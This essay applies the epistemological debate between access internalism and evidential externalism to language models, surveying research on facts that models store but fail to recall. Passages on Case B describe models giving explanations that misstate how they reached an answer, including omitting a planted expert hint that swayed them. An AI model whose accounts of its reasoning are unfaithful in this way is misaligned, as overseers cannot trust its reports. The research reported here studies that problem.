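# Access internalism and evidential externalism applied to trained neural networks

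## What evidence and access mean, and what a trained network stores

Access internalism and evidential externalism are opposing views in epistemology about what it takes to have a piece of evidence. Access internalists hold that a person's evidence must be available to that person on reflection. Evidential externalists hold that what evidence a person has can depend on facts the person can't discover by reflection. Philosophers developed both views for human thinkers, but the same disagreement arises over language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to continue a passage or answer a question. A model may correctly state that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet give the wrong name when asked which famous band played its first gig there. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) uses this example to illustrate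 a common kind of error, not to report a result for any particular model. Was the fact about Oasis part of the model's evidence when it gave the wrong name?

If the stored information was part of the model's evidence, the model went wrong despite having it, much like a juror who overlooks testimony from earlier in the day. If it was not, the mistake is closer to that of someone who has never heard of the club. Little published work addresses the question in this form. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) applies internalist ideas to language models, but it is about justification rather than the possession of evidence, and it derives duties for human professionals and citizens. Any verdict about networks therefore has to be derived from the conditions that each view sets for people, and is not a position that the view's defenders have taken.

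### Evidence, and having it

In a courtroom, evidence can be a physical object, such as a knife or a stained dress. Philosophers have mostly used the word for something else, but they disagree about what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006) lists sense data, the stimulation of sensory receptors, current mental states and known propositions among the candidates. Whatever it is, evidence affects what it is reasonable for someone to believe, which ultimately depends on their total evidence. For example, a stranger's statement that his name is Fritz gives good reason to believe it, until one learns that he is a pathological liar.

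The philosopher Timothy Williamson, in *E = K, but what about R?*, argues that evidence must consist of propositions, claims that are true or false, because of the roles it plays. Evidence rules out hypotheses by being inconsistent with them, good hypotheses explain it, and the probability of a hypothesis is conditional on it. The proposition that there is blood on a knife can be inconsistent with a hypothesis, but the knife itself cannot.

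The proposition that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk is true and of the right sort to be evidence. But a proposition can be true without being part of anyone's evidence, as with fingerprints on a gun that nobody has found. Evidence possession is the relation an agent must have to a fact or state for it to count as that agent's evidence. The encyclopedia entry leaves open what this relation is, and access internalists and evidential externalists disagree about it.

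Possessing evidence also differs from using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* gives the example of Alice, whose evidence supports the belief that housing prices will go up, although she has not worked through that evidence and has no view on whether they will. Alice has justification for the belief, which epistemologists call propositional justification. To have doxastic justification, which is to hold the belief justifiably, she must form the belief and base it on the right things, which may mean that the evidence has to cause it. If she took the forecast from a horoscope instead, she would still have propositional justification, but her belief would not be based on it.

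### What each view requires

Access internalism began as a thesis about justification. *Internalism Defended* (Feldman and Conee 2001) quotes several formulations, including Laurence BonJour's, which requires that every factor needed to justify a belief be cognitively accessible to the believer. Bernhard Salow, in *Elusive Externalism*, explains how the thesis carries over to evidence. If a thinker can always tell by reflection whether a belief is justified, and justified beliefs are those that conform to the thinker's evidence, then the thinker must always be able to tell by reflection what that evidence is. Applied to evidence, access internalism is the view that something is an agent's evidence only if the agent can become aware of it by reflection, whether or not the agent is reflecting at the moment. Reflection here includes introspection, reasoning, and memory of what one learned in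 those ways.

Full access would involve two principles. Positive access is the principle that if something is your evidence, you can tell by reflection that it is. Negative access is the principle that if something is not your evidence, you can tell by reflection that it is not. Salow states both in terms of having conclusive evidence about one's evidence. Both require awareness of whether an item is evidence, which is more than awareness of the item itself.

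Salow illustrates the failure of negative access with a white wall under red light. Someone looking at the wall takes it to be red. Because it is not red, her evidence cannot include the proposition that it is, but she has no reason to suspect this. Salow argues that externalists have to give up negative access because of cases like this one, though some may be able to keep positive access. This difference matters for the Oasis example. A model that confidently asserts a falsehood resembles the person looking at the wall, and externalists already expect such cases. A stored truth that counted as the model's evidence, though nothing like reflection could reveal that it did, would be a counterexample to positive access. An externalist who accepted it would have to reject positive access, which the wall case does not require.

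Feldman and Conee distinguish access internalism, which they call accessibilism, from mentalism, the view that justification depends only on the agent's mental states, whether or not they are accessible. According to mentalism, if any two possible individuals are exactly alike mentally, the same beliefs are justified for them to the same extent. Their statement of the view covers dispositional states as well as present ones, and one of the two approaches they mainly defend counts whatever memory retains as relevant to justification. A memory that its owner cannot retrieve might therefore affect justification according to mentalism but not according to access internalism. Gertler (2015), in *Internalism, Externalism, and Accessibilism*, starts from the same ambiguity in the word "internalism" and argues that the focus on thinkers' access to their own thoughts is misplaced.

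Neither view uses physical location to decide what is internal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on justification points out that epistemologists may class the acidity of a person's blood as external, even though it is inside the body, because it does not directly shape the person's perspective and the person cannot discover it by reflection. Similarly, the fact that a network's storage is inside the machine does not by itself show that what it stores is internal to the network.

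Giada Fratantonio's *Evidential Internalism and Evidential Externalism* (2019) introduces externalism with two internal duplicates, agents who are alike in every internal respect but may differ in their surroundings or history. Gary and Barry both have an experience as of two bananas in a bowl and believe that the bananas are there. Gary is right, but Barry is a brain in a vat, deceived about nearly everything. Internalists about evidence hold that the two have the same evidence, and externalists deny it. Fratantonio's definition refers to mental states that need not entail anything about the outside world. A wider definition of evidential externalism, on which an agent's evidence can depend on matters the agent cannot detect by reflection, suits networks better. The two definitions classify some people differently. A mentalist who counts irretrievable memories as evidence is an externalist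 on the wider definition, even if that mentalist holds that Gary and Barry have exactly the same evidence.

Williamson's theory is the standard example of externalism. It holds that an agent's total evidence is exactly the set of truths the agent knows (E=K). Gary knows that there are bananas in the bowl and Barry does not, so their evidence differs. All evidence is true, because nobody can know a falsehood. People are often in no position to know whether they know something, so Williamson accepts that they are often in no position to know whether a proposition is part of their evidence. On E=K, the puzzle about Oasis becomes whether the model knew the answer it failed to give.

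Evidential externalism differs from reliabilism, although both give weight to facts that a thinker may be unable to detect. In the simplest version of reliabilism, a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to yield true beliefs, and evidence plays no role. A reliable clairvoyant would therefore be justified even if all her evidence suggested that she had no such gift. Reliabilists usually modify the theory to avoid that result. An evidential externalist can reject reliabilism entirely and hold, as Fratantonio notes, that evidence alone determines what a person is justified in believing. The two doctrines can also be combined, for instance in a theory on which a person's evidence consists of the propositions she is justified in believing, and reliability determines whether she is justified. The distinction is easy to miss with language models because the most familiar measurements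 are scores on factual tests. A high score is a sign of reliability, but it doesn't show what evidence, if any, the model had for a particular answer.

### Weights, context and output

A language model consists mainly of weights, often billions of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed during use. The network uses the weights to compute activations, which are temporary numbers that depend on the input. It then uses the activations to compute a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The program running the model commonly draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and the resulting text is called sampled output. The same question can get different answers on different tries, so a single wrong answer proves little. Calderon and colleagues collect eight responses to each question and check whether more than half of the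 gradable ones are correct. The context window is the text the model can take into account at one time, including its own output so far. Many models also generate thinking, which is intermediate text or tokens that come before the final answer and become part of the context for it.

A model encodes a fact if its weights store that fact, and recalls the fact if it produces it in reply to a question. Researchers can't read facts directly off the weights, so they test for encoding indirectly. Calderon and colleagues show a model the passage in which a fact originally appeared, cut off just before the crucial name or date, and check whether the model can supply it. Other researchers use a probe, a small classifier trained to read information from a model's activations. A successful probe shows only that the classifier can find the information there. Eftekharizadeh (2026) stresses in *What Would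 Falsify It?* that a probe can recover a variable even if the network makes no causal use of it.

A model has different access to text in its context window than to facts stored in its weights. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two, mainly using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. One of their data sets pairs the names of fictional celebrities with descriptions, such as the director of an imaginary film. For the celebrities in the test, the text always put the name before the description, while the test gave the description first and asked for the name. With the whole data set in the context window, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect. After fine-tuning, which is further training that adjusts the weights on the new facts, its accuracy was near zero, and it always preferred names that had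 served as completions during training.

The contrast has exceptions. Putting the facts in context helped less when they involved invented words instead of celebrities ("femp are more dangerous than glon"). And fine-tuning alone led to some correct reversals, at a rate above chance, when a fact belonged to a larger coherent body of knowledge, perhaps because the model could also reach the answer through related facts. Still, a model can generally do more with a sentence in its context than with the same sentence it was trained on.

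Machine-learning researchers sometimes use "evidence" only for text in the context window. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), for example, reports how a model's confidence and accuracy change when the prompt supplies true, conflicting or irrelevant evidence. This usage is convenient for an experiment, but it makes the prompt evidence by stipulation and does not address the weights, where the difficulty in the Oasis example arises.

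It is unclear whether the weights store the truth about Oasis as one item. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained fairly small models by methods that do enable them to reverse facts, and found that the activations for a fact lay far from those for its reverse. A linear probe also failed to distinguish the step from a fact to its reverse from the step to another fact. That other fact was unrelated under one training method and about the same subject under another. These results suggest two separate entries, though a nonlinear link between them is possible. But if evidence consists of propositions, a single truth answers both the question that starts from the band and the question that starts from the club, and a network might store that truth in a form that lets it answer only one of them.

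### Two test cases

Case A is a latent fact, meaning a truth that a model fails to report when asked, although tests indicate that the model encodes it. In the Oasis example, which represents this case, the model gives the right club when asked about the band but the wrong band when asked about the club. Experiments indicate that such failures are common and that thinking corrects many of them, so Case A concerns the moment when the model gives the wrong name without thinking.

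Case B is a correct answer whose grounds the model cannot report. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar case in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the network uses parallel paths. One approximates the sum, another computes its last digit, and together they produce 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic cautions that its tools capture only a fraction of the computation. If the reconstruction is roughly right, then, as in the story of Alice and the horoscope, the model can state a good justification for its answer, but the answer seems to rest on something else.

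The example shows only that the model did not report its grounds, whereas case B assumes that it could not. Eftekharizadeh's experiments show why the second claim is hard to infer from the first. They added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had concluded in favour of a particular wrong option. In three models this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Yet in three of the four models tested, the explanations attributed the answer to the sentence in 1.8 percent of items or fewer. The sentence was in the context window throughout, so being there does not guarantee that a model will report it. But the computation that produced the explanation may have used the sentence even though the explanation omitted it, and we cannot tell from the written explanation alone. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) explores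 whether training can improve such reports by drawing on privileged access, which is access to one's own states that does not rest on evidence equally open to an outside observer. It proposes comparing a model's explanations of itself with those of methods derived from other models.

We can ask of each view whether the disputed item is part of the model's evidence, and which facts about the model determine this. In case A, the item is the truth about Oasis. In case B, it is the intermediate results, such as the truth that the sum ends in 5, and we can also ask whether grounds the model can't state can justify its answer. An access internalist has to find something in the network that counts as reflection and determine what it can access. A mentalist has to decide whether information in the weights, or in activations that last for a single computation, amounts to a mental state. A defender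 of E=K has to decide whether the model knows the truth in question, which requires deciding whether the model believes it, since knowledge entails belief on Williamson's account.

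## Experiments on facts a model stores but does not report

Case A assumes that a network can store a truth and still fail to report it. A wrong answer alone can't show this, because a model that had never encountered the fact would also get the question wrong. Researchers have therefore looked for the missing fact by using probes, or by giving the model the text in which the fact originally appeared or the start of the answer. Each method adds something to the plain question, so a success might come partly from the addition and not entirely from what the weights store.

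### Reading answers from activations

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, wanted to compare what a model produces with what its activations contain, and so needed one measure of knowledge for both. A single answer would not do, since it varies with phrasing and chance. They looked instead at how highly the model scores each plausible answer to a question. Pair every correct answer with every incorrect one. The model's knowledge of the fact, K, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score:

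K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) ÷ (all pairs)

If K is 1, every correct answer outranks every incorrect one, and Gekhman and colleagues say that the model knows the fact perfectly. This technical use of "know" leaves open whether the model knows anything in the philosophers' sense.

K depends on where the scores come from. External scores use only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. One is the probability of generating the answer, another adjusts that probability for the answer's length, and a third is the probability that the model will label the answer correct when shown it. The internal score comes from a probe, here a linear classifier that uses the model's activations for a question and an answer to estimate whether the answer is right. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if the internal score gives a higher average K than every external score,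 by a statistically significant margin.

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, three open models with seven to nine billion weights each, on about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, the makers of products, musicians' record labels and the authors of books. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each model, had another model grade them, and added the correct answer from the data set whenever the samples lacked it. The probe gave a higher average K than any external score for every model and every type of question. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

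One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. There were two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, making eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of generating them put three pairs in the right order, and asking the model to check each answer put five in the right order. The probe ordered all eight correctly, but it gave "Volvo Buses" only a 47% chance of being correct and "Volvo" 8%. K measures the order of the answers, so a model can score a perfect 1 on a question even if the probe rates every answer as probably incorrect.

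For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9%, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, but the model had never generated it. That share fell to 7.2% when the model also had to give the right answer a probability below 1%. These cases are the clearest candidates for facts that repeating the question would not bring out. When the correct answer was always included among the candidates, the probe's top choice was right for 32% of questions, compared with 21% for the model's ordinary answers.

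A probe learns from labelled examples, so some of the knowledge it seems to find in the model may come from its own training. To guard against this, Gekhman and colleagues removed from the training data any questions that overlapped with the test facts, and chose relations for which a guess would rarely succeed (there are far more possible spouses than capital cities). They also trained the probe mainly on questions the model had answered correctly, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one from the same model. This encouraged the probe to distinguish correct from wrong answers to the same question, which is harder than detecting that the model is generally good at questions of that kind. A probe trained this way can't have memorised who makes the B58, but it could still have learned what correct answers tend to look like.

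*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) gives some reason to worry about that. In the usual setting, where a model generates the candidate answers, a baseline using ten surface features of each answer matched or beat probes in transfer tests. The paper also reports that rough rules for labelling answers can create a signal that a probe then appears to discover. Gekhman and colleagues checked their labels by hand on 1,080 answers and found the grader more than 99% accurate overall, but the concern about surface features still applies.

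The same paper argues that most "hidden" knowledge is already in the model's output probabilities. In a controlled task with exact labels, the gap between a model's scores for "yes" and "no" ranked valid items above invalid ones almost as well as a probe did. The probe's advantage was 0.076 for a model with 0.6 billion weights and only 0.008 for one with 8 billion. The models' replies were unreliable because a roughly constant offset pushed the scores towards one reply, and correcting a single number fixed most of the problem. This is an objection to the word "hidden" more than to the claim that the model stores the information. If the paper is right, the information reaches the final step of the computation and is lost when the model selects a reply. The finding may not fully apply to questions like the one about the B58, where the probe beat the model's own check.

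Another worry is that probes detect something other than truth. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling a learned association. A model that has often seen Barack Obama's name near "Chicago" may use the same association to say correctly that Obama studied there and incorrectly that he was born there. To identify such errors, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the output changed for 12,293 queries on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. By their criterion, about 16% of Llama's errors came from strong associations with the subject.

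They then tested how well various detectors told errors from correct answers, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On Llama, the detectors scored 0.86 to 0.93 for errors without a strong association but only 0.48 to 0.69 for errors with one. The best probe of internal states scored 0.69 on the latter. A probe's high score for an answer may therefore mean only that the model strongly connects that answer with the subject.

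This doesn't overturn the results on ranking. Cheang and colleagues compared answers to different questions, while Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question, including wrong ones that the model favoured. A probe that tracked only the strongest association would probably have put "BMW" first in the B58 example, but it put "BMW" fifth out of six. The probe could still have found a link between the B58 and Volvo's buses that nothing in the network marks as true. Such a link would be enough for encoding but may not be enough for belief.

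### Returning a fact to its source

Probes require access to a model's activations, which companies rarely give to outsiders. Calderon and colleagues used only the text that models produce, so they could test commercial models as well as open ones. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One fact is that three former members of another band formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The encoding test cuts off the Wikipedia passage just before Paterson's name, and a variant ends the passage with a direct question about the name. A model counts as encoding the fact if it usually gives the name in either version.

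To count as knowing the fact, the model must answer four questions correctly without the passage. Two ask for the bassist in different words, and two give the bassist and ask for the band. One success is enough for encoding because the answer must have come from somewhere, and failures on other prompts don't change that. Knowing is supposed to be robust, so a model that can name the bassist only when the question resembles Wikipedia doesn't count as knowing the fact. Some of the gap between encoding and knowing arises because the standard for knowing is so strict that a model fails it even with three of the four answers correct.

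Each fact falls into one of five profiles, depending on its results on the two tests, the second of which is run both with and without thinking. The table shows the percentage of facts in each profile for three of the models.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 |
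| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Calderon and colleagues report that frontier models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, though GPT-5.2 encoded 92%. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 failed to recall 26 to 34% without thinking and 11 to 12% with it. The gap between storage and recall was wider for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. Among the facts it encoded, it could directly recall 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones.

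The obvious objection is that the passage helps the model guess. A typical passage is about 100 words long, and the one about Love and Money gives the band's city, musical style and other members. Calderon and colleagues tried to select facts that a reader could not guess from the passage, and they did not allow thinking during the encoding test. Frontier models still encoded nearly all the facts when the researchers required almost every answer to be correct. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, encoded only 14% of the facts, so the passages don't make the answers obvious. But larger models may be better at guessing as well as at storing facts. Testing models on passages about invented bands would help separate the two, because the models would have no stored facts about those bands.

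In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that the model encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts it had failed to encode. This is what one would expect if thinking mostly helps a model find what it has stored. The models also became more consistent in their correct answers when they thought, so thinking was not merely producing a wider range of guesses. Calderon and colleagues concede that the pattern doesn't rule out inference, because a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

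The main complication in the Oasis example is the direction of the question. The encoding tests always follow the order of the source text, but half of the questions that test knowledge reverse it. Reversing a question usually made a significant difference to the results, but rephrasing it did not. In the larger models, 40 to 50% of the failures occurred only on reverse questions. These count as failures of recall only if "Oasis first played at the Boardwalk" and "the band that first played at the Boardwalk was Oasis" are one stored fact.

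Calderon and colleagues defend the assumption with multiple-choice questions. When models could choose from four options, reverse questions were about as easy as direct ones, or easier. They infer that the models have the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one. However, the options included the name "Oasis", so a model that stored only the link from the band to the club could check whether each name led to the Boardwalk. The results therefore support the claim that the model stores the truth in some form, but they don't show that it also stores the reverse link.

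### Supplying the first token

People with a word on the tip of their tongue can often produce it once they hear its first sound. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested a similar cue on 16 open models with 270 million to 72 billion weights. They placed the first token of the correct answer at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue. Their main results exclude questions with single-token answers, because the cue would give away the whole answer. On three sets of English trivia questions, the cue corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors.

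The improvement depends on giving the model the correct first token, not just on starting its reply. A random first token made every model less accurate. In checks on two Llama models, a plausible but wrong first token lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 percentage points, and in the smaller model a generic opening with no information about the answer made almost no difference. But a correct first token also provides information about the answer. Someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics might say "Paris" on hearing that it starts with P. Sok and colleagues accept that a corrected answer doesn't by itself show that the model had encoded the fact.

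They first tested whether the information in the cue could alone explain the improvement. If it could, the cue should help most when only one answer in the data set begins with that token. They took questions where the correct first token was not among the model's own likely first tokens, and compared the cue with the best result from those likely tokens. The cue's advantage was about 8 points when only one answer began with the token, and 10 to 16 points when between 2 and 20 answers shared it. When several answers share a token, the model has to use the question as well as the cue to reach the right one.

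A second control tests recognition more directly. Sok and colleagues took questions for which the correct answer's first token was not among those the model rated likely, and paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two about cities. They gave the model each question with its own correct first token and with its partner's, focusing on cases in which the model had initially given the two tokens similar probabilities. A model that used the token only as a hint should respond to both in the same way. Either token usually made the model abandon its original answer. But in the four models tested, the continuation was more confident after the correct token than after the wrong one for 60 to 67% of the questions, compared with 50% expected by chance. A more confident continuation is one in which the model's probabilities were concentrated on fewer possible next tokens.

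The result is well above chance for the questions as a group, but it doesn't establish whether the model has stored the answer to any particular one. Suppose a model always favours the correct start when it has stored the answer, and otherwise favours either start equally often. A rate of 60 to 67% would then mean that it had stored the answers to between a fifth and a third of these questions. Partial information could also produce some of the preference. For example, a question about a Japanese novelist may make a Japanese name easier to continue, even if the model has never stored the novelist's name. Matching the starting probabilities removes some, but probably not all, of this effect.

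For Llama-3.1 8B, Sok and colleagues tried every letter and digit as the start of an answer and used the model's own probabilities to choose among the 36 results. At least one of the results was correct for 64% of the questions, but the method chose a correct one for only 52%, compared with 50% for the model's ordinary answers. When the model's original start was wrong, the method usually still chose it.

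Sok and colleagues also compared the cue with thinking. Among the questions where the cue corrected an error, Llama-3.1 8B answered 77% correctly in at least one of 16 attempts at step-by-step reasoning, and the 70B model answered 62%. Among all the questions the models had got wrong, the figures were 59% and 47%. Sok and colleagues attribute the criterion of one success in 16 attempts to Calderon and colleagues, who in fact test encoding with the source passage and without thinking, and require most answers to be correct. One success in 16 could be a lucky guess. Still, the overlap shows that two different kinds of help tend to work on the same questions, which is easier to explain if the weights store something relevant to the answer.

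### Four grades of retrievability

These experiments suggest sorting latent facts into grades by the help a model needs to produce them. A fact belongs to the earliest grade whose test it passes. The grades don't form a strict scale of difficulty, since none of the three main studies ran all the tests on the same facts.

**Thinking.** The model gets the answer right after generating intermediate text of its own, without any outside information. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that thinking lets models answer simple factual questions whose answers are otherwise practically out of reach. However, a false statement in the intermediate text makes a false final answer more likely. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on trivia and found that their default thinking did not recall facts as well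 as it could, and that further training improved it. A fact can therefore move into this grade because the model has learned to search better, even if it has learned nothing new about the subject.

The model completes the answer when it is given the first token as a cue. It can't use this method alone, because someone else has to know the answer to supply the cue.

In the **source-like context** test, the model produces the answer when it sees the passage in which the fact originally appeared. The passage contains no part of the answer but far more related information than a single token does, so it is debatable whether it helps more than a cue. GPT-5 passed this test for about 12% of the facts but still failed to recall them when it answered questions with thinking. It might have recalled some of them with a cue.

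In some cases the model doesn't produce the answer, but a probe, which is a classifier trained on the model's activations, can pick it out. The best candidates are the 9% of questions in *Inside-Out* on which Gekhman and colleagues found that the probe ranked the right answer first but the model never generated it. Multiple-choice tests give weaker evidence. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports that probes trained to identify the correct option were more accurate than the models' own answers. Other probes predicted which option the model would choose, often with more than 90% accuracy, so the activations carried information about both the right answer and the wrong one the model was about to give. But the correct option was already in the context window, and the probes trained to identify it may have detected how well it fitted the question.

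Assigning a fact to this last grade is always provisional. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may elicit facts that seem accessible only through a model's internals. All 1,000 attempts in *Inside-Out* used the same wording, with no thinking, cue or source passage, so some of those facts may belong in an earlier grade.

The Oasis example most likely belongs to the first grade, at least for a model like GPT-5. GPT-5 did 9 percentage points worse on reverse questions than on direct ones without thinking, but 2 points worse with thinking.

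## The case for requiring access on reflection

A model that can retrieve the fact about Oasis by thinking may still give the wrong name when it answers immediately. An access internalist has to decide whether the fact was available on reflection at that moment. The answer depends on what access involves and why it should be required. Most arguments for the requirement concern justification, but they carry over to evidence in the way Salow describes.

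### Grounds and their adequacy

A thinker can have access to the grounds of a belief without being able to tell whether they are adequate. Egeland Harouny (2020), in *Internalism and the Nature of Justification*, gives the example of Johnny, whose ground for believing that Reykjavik is the capital of Iceland is his memory of a trustworthy geography teacher telling him so. Johnny can call up the memory, but as far as he can tell, it has no bearing on what the capital is.

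According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some access internalists require access only to grounds, while Roderick Chisholm, Carl Ginet and Declan Smithies also require access to the adequacy of those grounds. Chisholm thought that a person could, "merely by reflecting upon his own conscious state", formulate principles for finding out whether any of his beliefs was justified. BonJour required even more. To be justified in a belief, a person had to believe, also with justification, both that it had some feature and that beliefs with this feature were very likely to be true. Richard Fumerton explains access as acquaintance, which is direct awareness of a thing rather than a judgement about it.

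William Alston held that a person's grounds must be accessible, but that the reliable connection to the truth that makes them good grounds need not be. He recognized that someone who can always tell what experiences she is having, but not which beliefs they support, can't use her experiences to regulate her beliefs. Smithies's *Why Justification Matters* concludes that Alston's compromise is unstable. The same difficulty could arise for a model that brings up several band names while thinking, including Oasis. The name is then available to the model, but it may be unable to tell whether it remembered the name or guessed it.

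### Norman the clairvoyant

BonJour's best-known argument concerns Norman, who is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects. Norman has no evidence that such a power exists or that he has it, and no evidence against either. One day his power leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City, though he has no other evidence of the President's whereabouts.

*Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (Hauptli 2013) describes a series of clairvoyants that ends with Norman. Samantha ignores evidence that the President is not where she believes he is. Casper has tried many times to confirm his power and failed. Maud's friends have given her massive evidence that nobody has such a power. An externalist can deny that these three have justified beliefs by adding that a justified believer must not have good reasons to doubt the belief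 or its source. Norman has no such reasons, so the added condition does not rule out his belief.

The encyclopedia sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. If externalists about knowledge are right, the external conditions that turn a belief into knowledge are also enough to justify it.
2. If they are right, Norman's belief is knowledge.
3. So if they are right, Norman's belief is justified.
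4. Norman's belief is not justified.
5. So externalists about knowledge are wrong.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. BonJour defends it by saying of Norman, "From his subjective perspective it is an accident that the belief is true." An observer who knew about Norman's power could use him as an instrument, much as one uses a thermometer, but Norman is not in the observer's position. BonJour also imagines that Norman has an ordinary, well-supported belief that the Attorney General is in Chicago. BonJour thinks that if Norman had to bet on one of the two beliefs, it would be rational to bet on the one about the Attorney General.

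*The Subject's Perspective Objection to Externalism and Why it Fails* objects that BonJour adds something to Norman's psychology by treating his belief as akin to an unfounded hunch. If the belief strikes Norman as a hunch, he has a reason to distrust it, and his case becomes more like Casper's. Sven Bernecker suggests that readers find Norman unjustified because they don't really accept that clairvoyance could be reliable. Egeland Harouny answers with Keith Lehrer's example of Mr Truetemp, who has a device in his head, secretly implanted by a surgeon, that measures the temperature and gives him accurate beliefs about it. It is easy to accept that a thermometer could be reliable, but Truetemp has no idea why these thoughts occur to him, and he seems to most philosophers no more justified than Norman.

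Even if Norman's belief is unjustified, access internalism doesn't follow. Egeland Harouny argues that the best explanation is that people with justification can always tell what justifies their beliefs. Externalists have other explanations. Harmen Ghijsen, for example, suggests that people have largely unconscious mechanisms for screening out dubious information, and that Norman's should have blocked the belief. To test this, Egeland Harouny imagines Norbert Jr., who lives at a time when natural selection has made clairvoyance common and adapted the screening mechanisms to let clairvoyant beliefs through. Nobody has told Norbert Jr. about the power. Egeland Harouny thinks Norbert Jr.'s clairvoyant beliefs are as unjustified as Norman's, but this is less compelling because the power resembles an ordinary sense.

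### Evidence as a guide

Internalists can avoid relying on intuitions about strange powers by arguing from what evidence is for. If evidence is supposed to guide belief, it seems that a thinker must be able to tell what the evidence is. We can set out the argument as follows:

1. A person's evidence determines what that person ought to believe.
2. If a person ought to respond in some way, the person must be able to respond in that way.
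3. A person can respond to evidence as they ought only if they can tell what it is.
4. So a person must be able to tell what their evidence is.

The second step comes from Ginet, who used it to argue that a thinker must be able to tell when justification is absent. It is open to counterexamples, since drugs, brainwashing or mental illness can make a person unable to believe what there is good reason to believe. Feldman compares believers to chefs, who ought to make delicious food even if they can't. The third step is also doubtful, since a person may respond correctly to something without being able to identify it. Externalists add that ordinary norms often fail to guide people in the required way. Someone may know not to turn up a radio that is already too loud, yet be unsure whether it is too loud. Williamson's anti-luminosity argument, if sound, extends this point to conditions inside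 the mind.

Smithies defends access without relying on Ginet's principle. He takes from Alston the idea that we have a concept of justification because we challenge one another's beliefs and defend our own. A justified belief is one that could survive this kind of critical reflection. Actual reflection can be careless, so the test has to be ideal reflection. The ideal reflector has no more information about the world than the actual thinker. She works out what that information gives her justification to believe and adjusts her beliefs to match. Writing J*p* for "one has justification to believe *p*", the argument is:

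1. J*p* if and only if one would believe *p* after ideal critical reflection.
2. One would believe *p* after ideal critical reflection if and only if JJ*p*, that is, one has justification to believe that J*p*.
3. So J*p* if and only if JJ*p*.

The conclusion is a form of positive access. Smithies derives negative access by extending the argument from belief to disbelief and withholding judgement, and by assuming that exactly one of the three attitudes is justified towards any proposition. If someone lacks justification to believe *p*, she has justification either to disbelieve it or to withhold judgement, and the extended argument implies that she has justification to believe that she does. Having justification for either attitude rules out having justification to believe *p*, so she also has justification to believe that she lacks justification to believe *p*.

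On this account, Norman's belief would not survive ideal reflection, because nothing in his information gives him justification to think that he has justification for it. It doesn't matter whether he actually reflects.

The second step holds because Smithies defines ideal reflection as bringing one's beliefs into line with what one has justification to think one has justification to believe. He admits that this is circular but denies that it is trivial, since it is a substantive claim that beliefs formed in this way are justified. An externalist can accept the second step and reject the first, on the grounds that something can justify a belief even if perfect reflection on the thinker's own information would miss it. Smithies replies that internalists need only claim that one important property of beliefs is accessible, and can agree that reliability, knowledge and truth are not. This more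 modest thesis is easier to defend, but an externalist might then say that a latent fact should be called "evidence" because it matters to one of those other properties.

### The dinner guest and the chicken sexers

Srinivasan (2020), in *Radical Externalism*, describes a case that seems to match Norman's but prompts the opposite verdict. Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, has dinner at a friend's home. The friend's father is polite and generous, but Nour comes away convinced that he is racist against Arabs. She goes over the evening and can't find anything he did to justify her conviction. In fact he is racist, and she has unconsciously picked up on subtle cues in his behaviour. She does this reliably but doesn't know that she has this sensitivity. Srinivasan thinks that Nour's belief is clearly justified. She argues that, since it resembles Norman's in every relevant way, internalists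 can't go on using Norman against externalism without explaining the difference.

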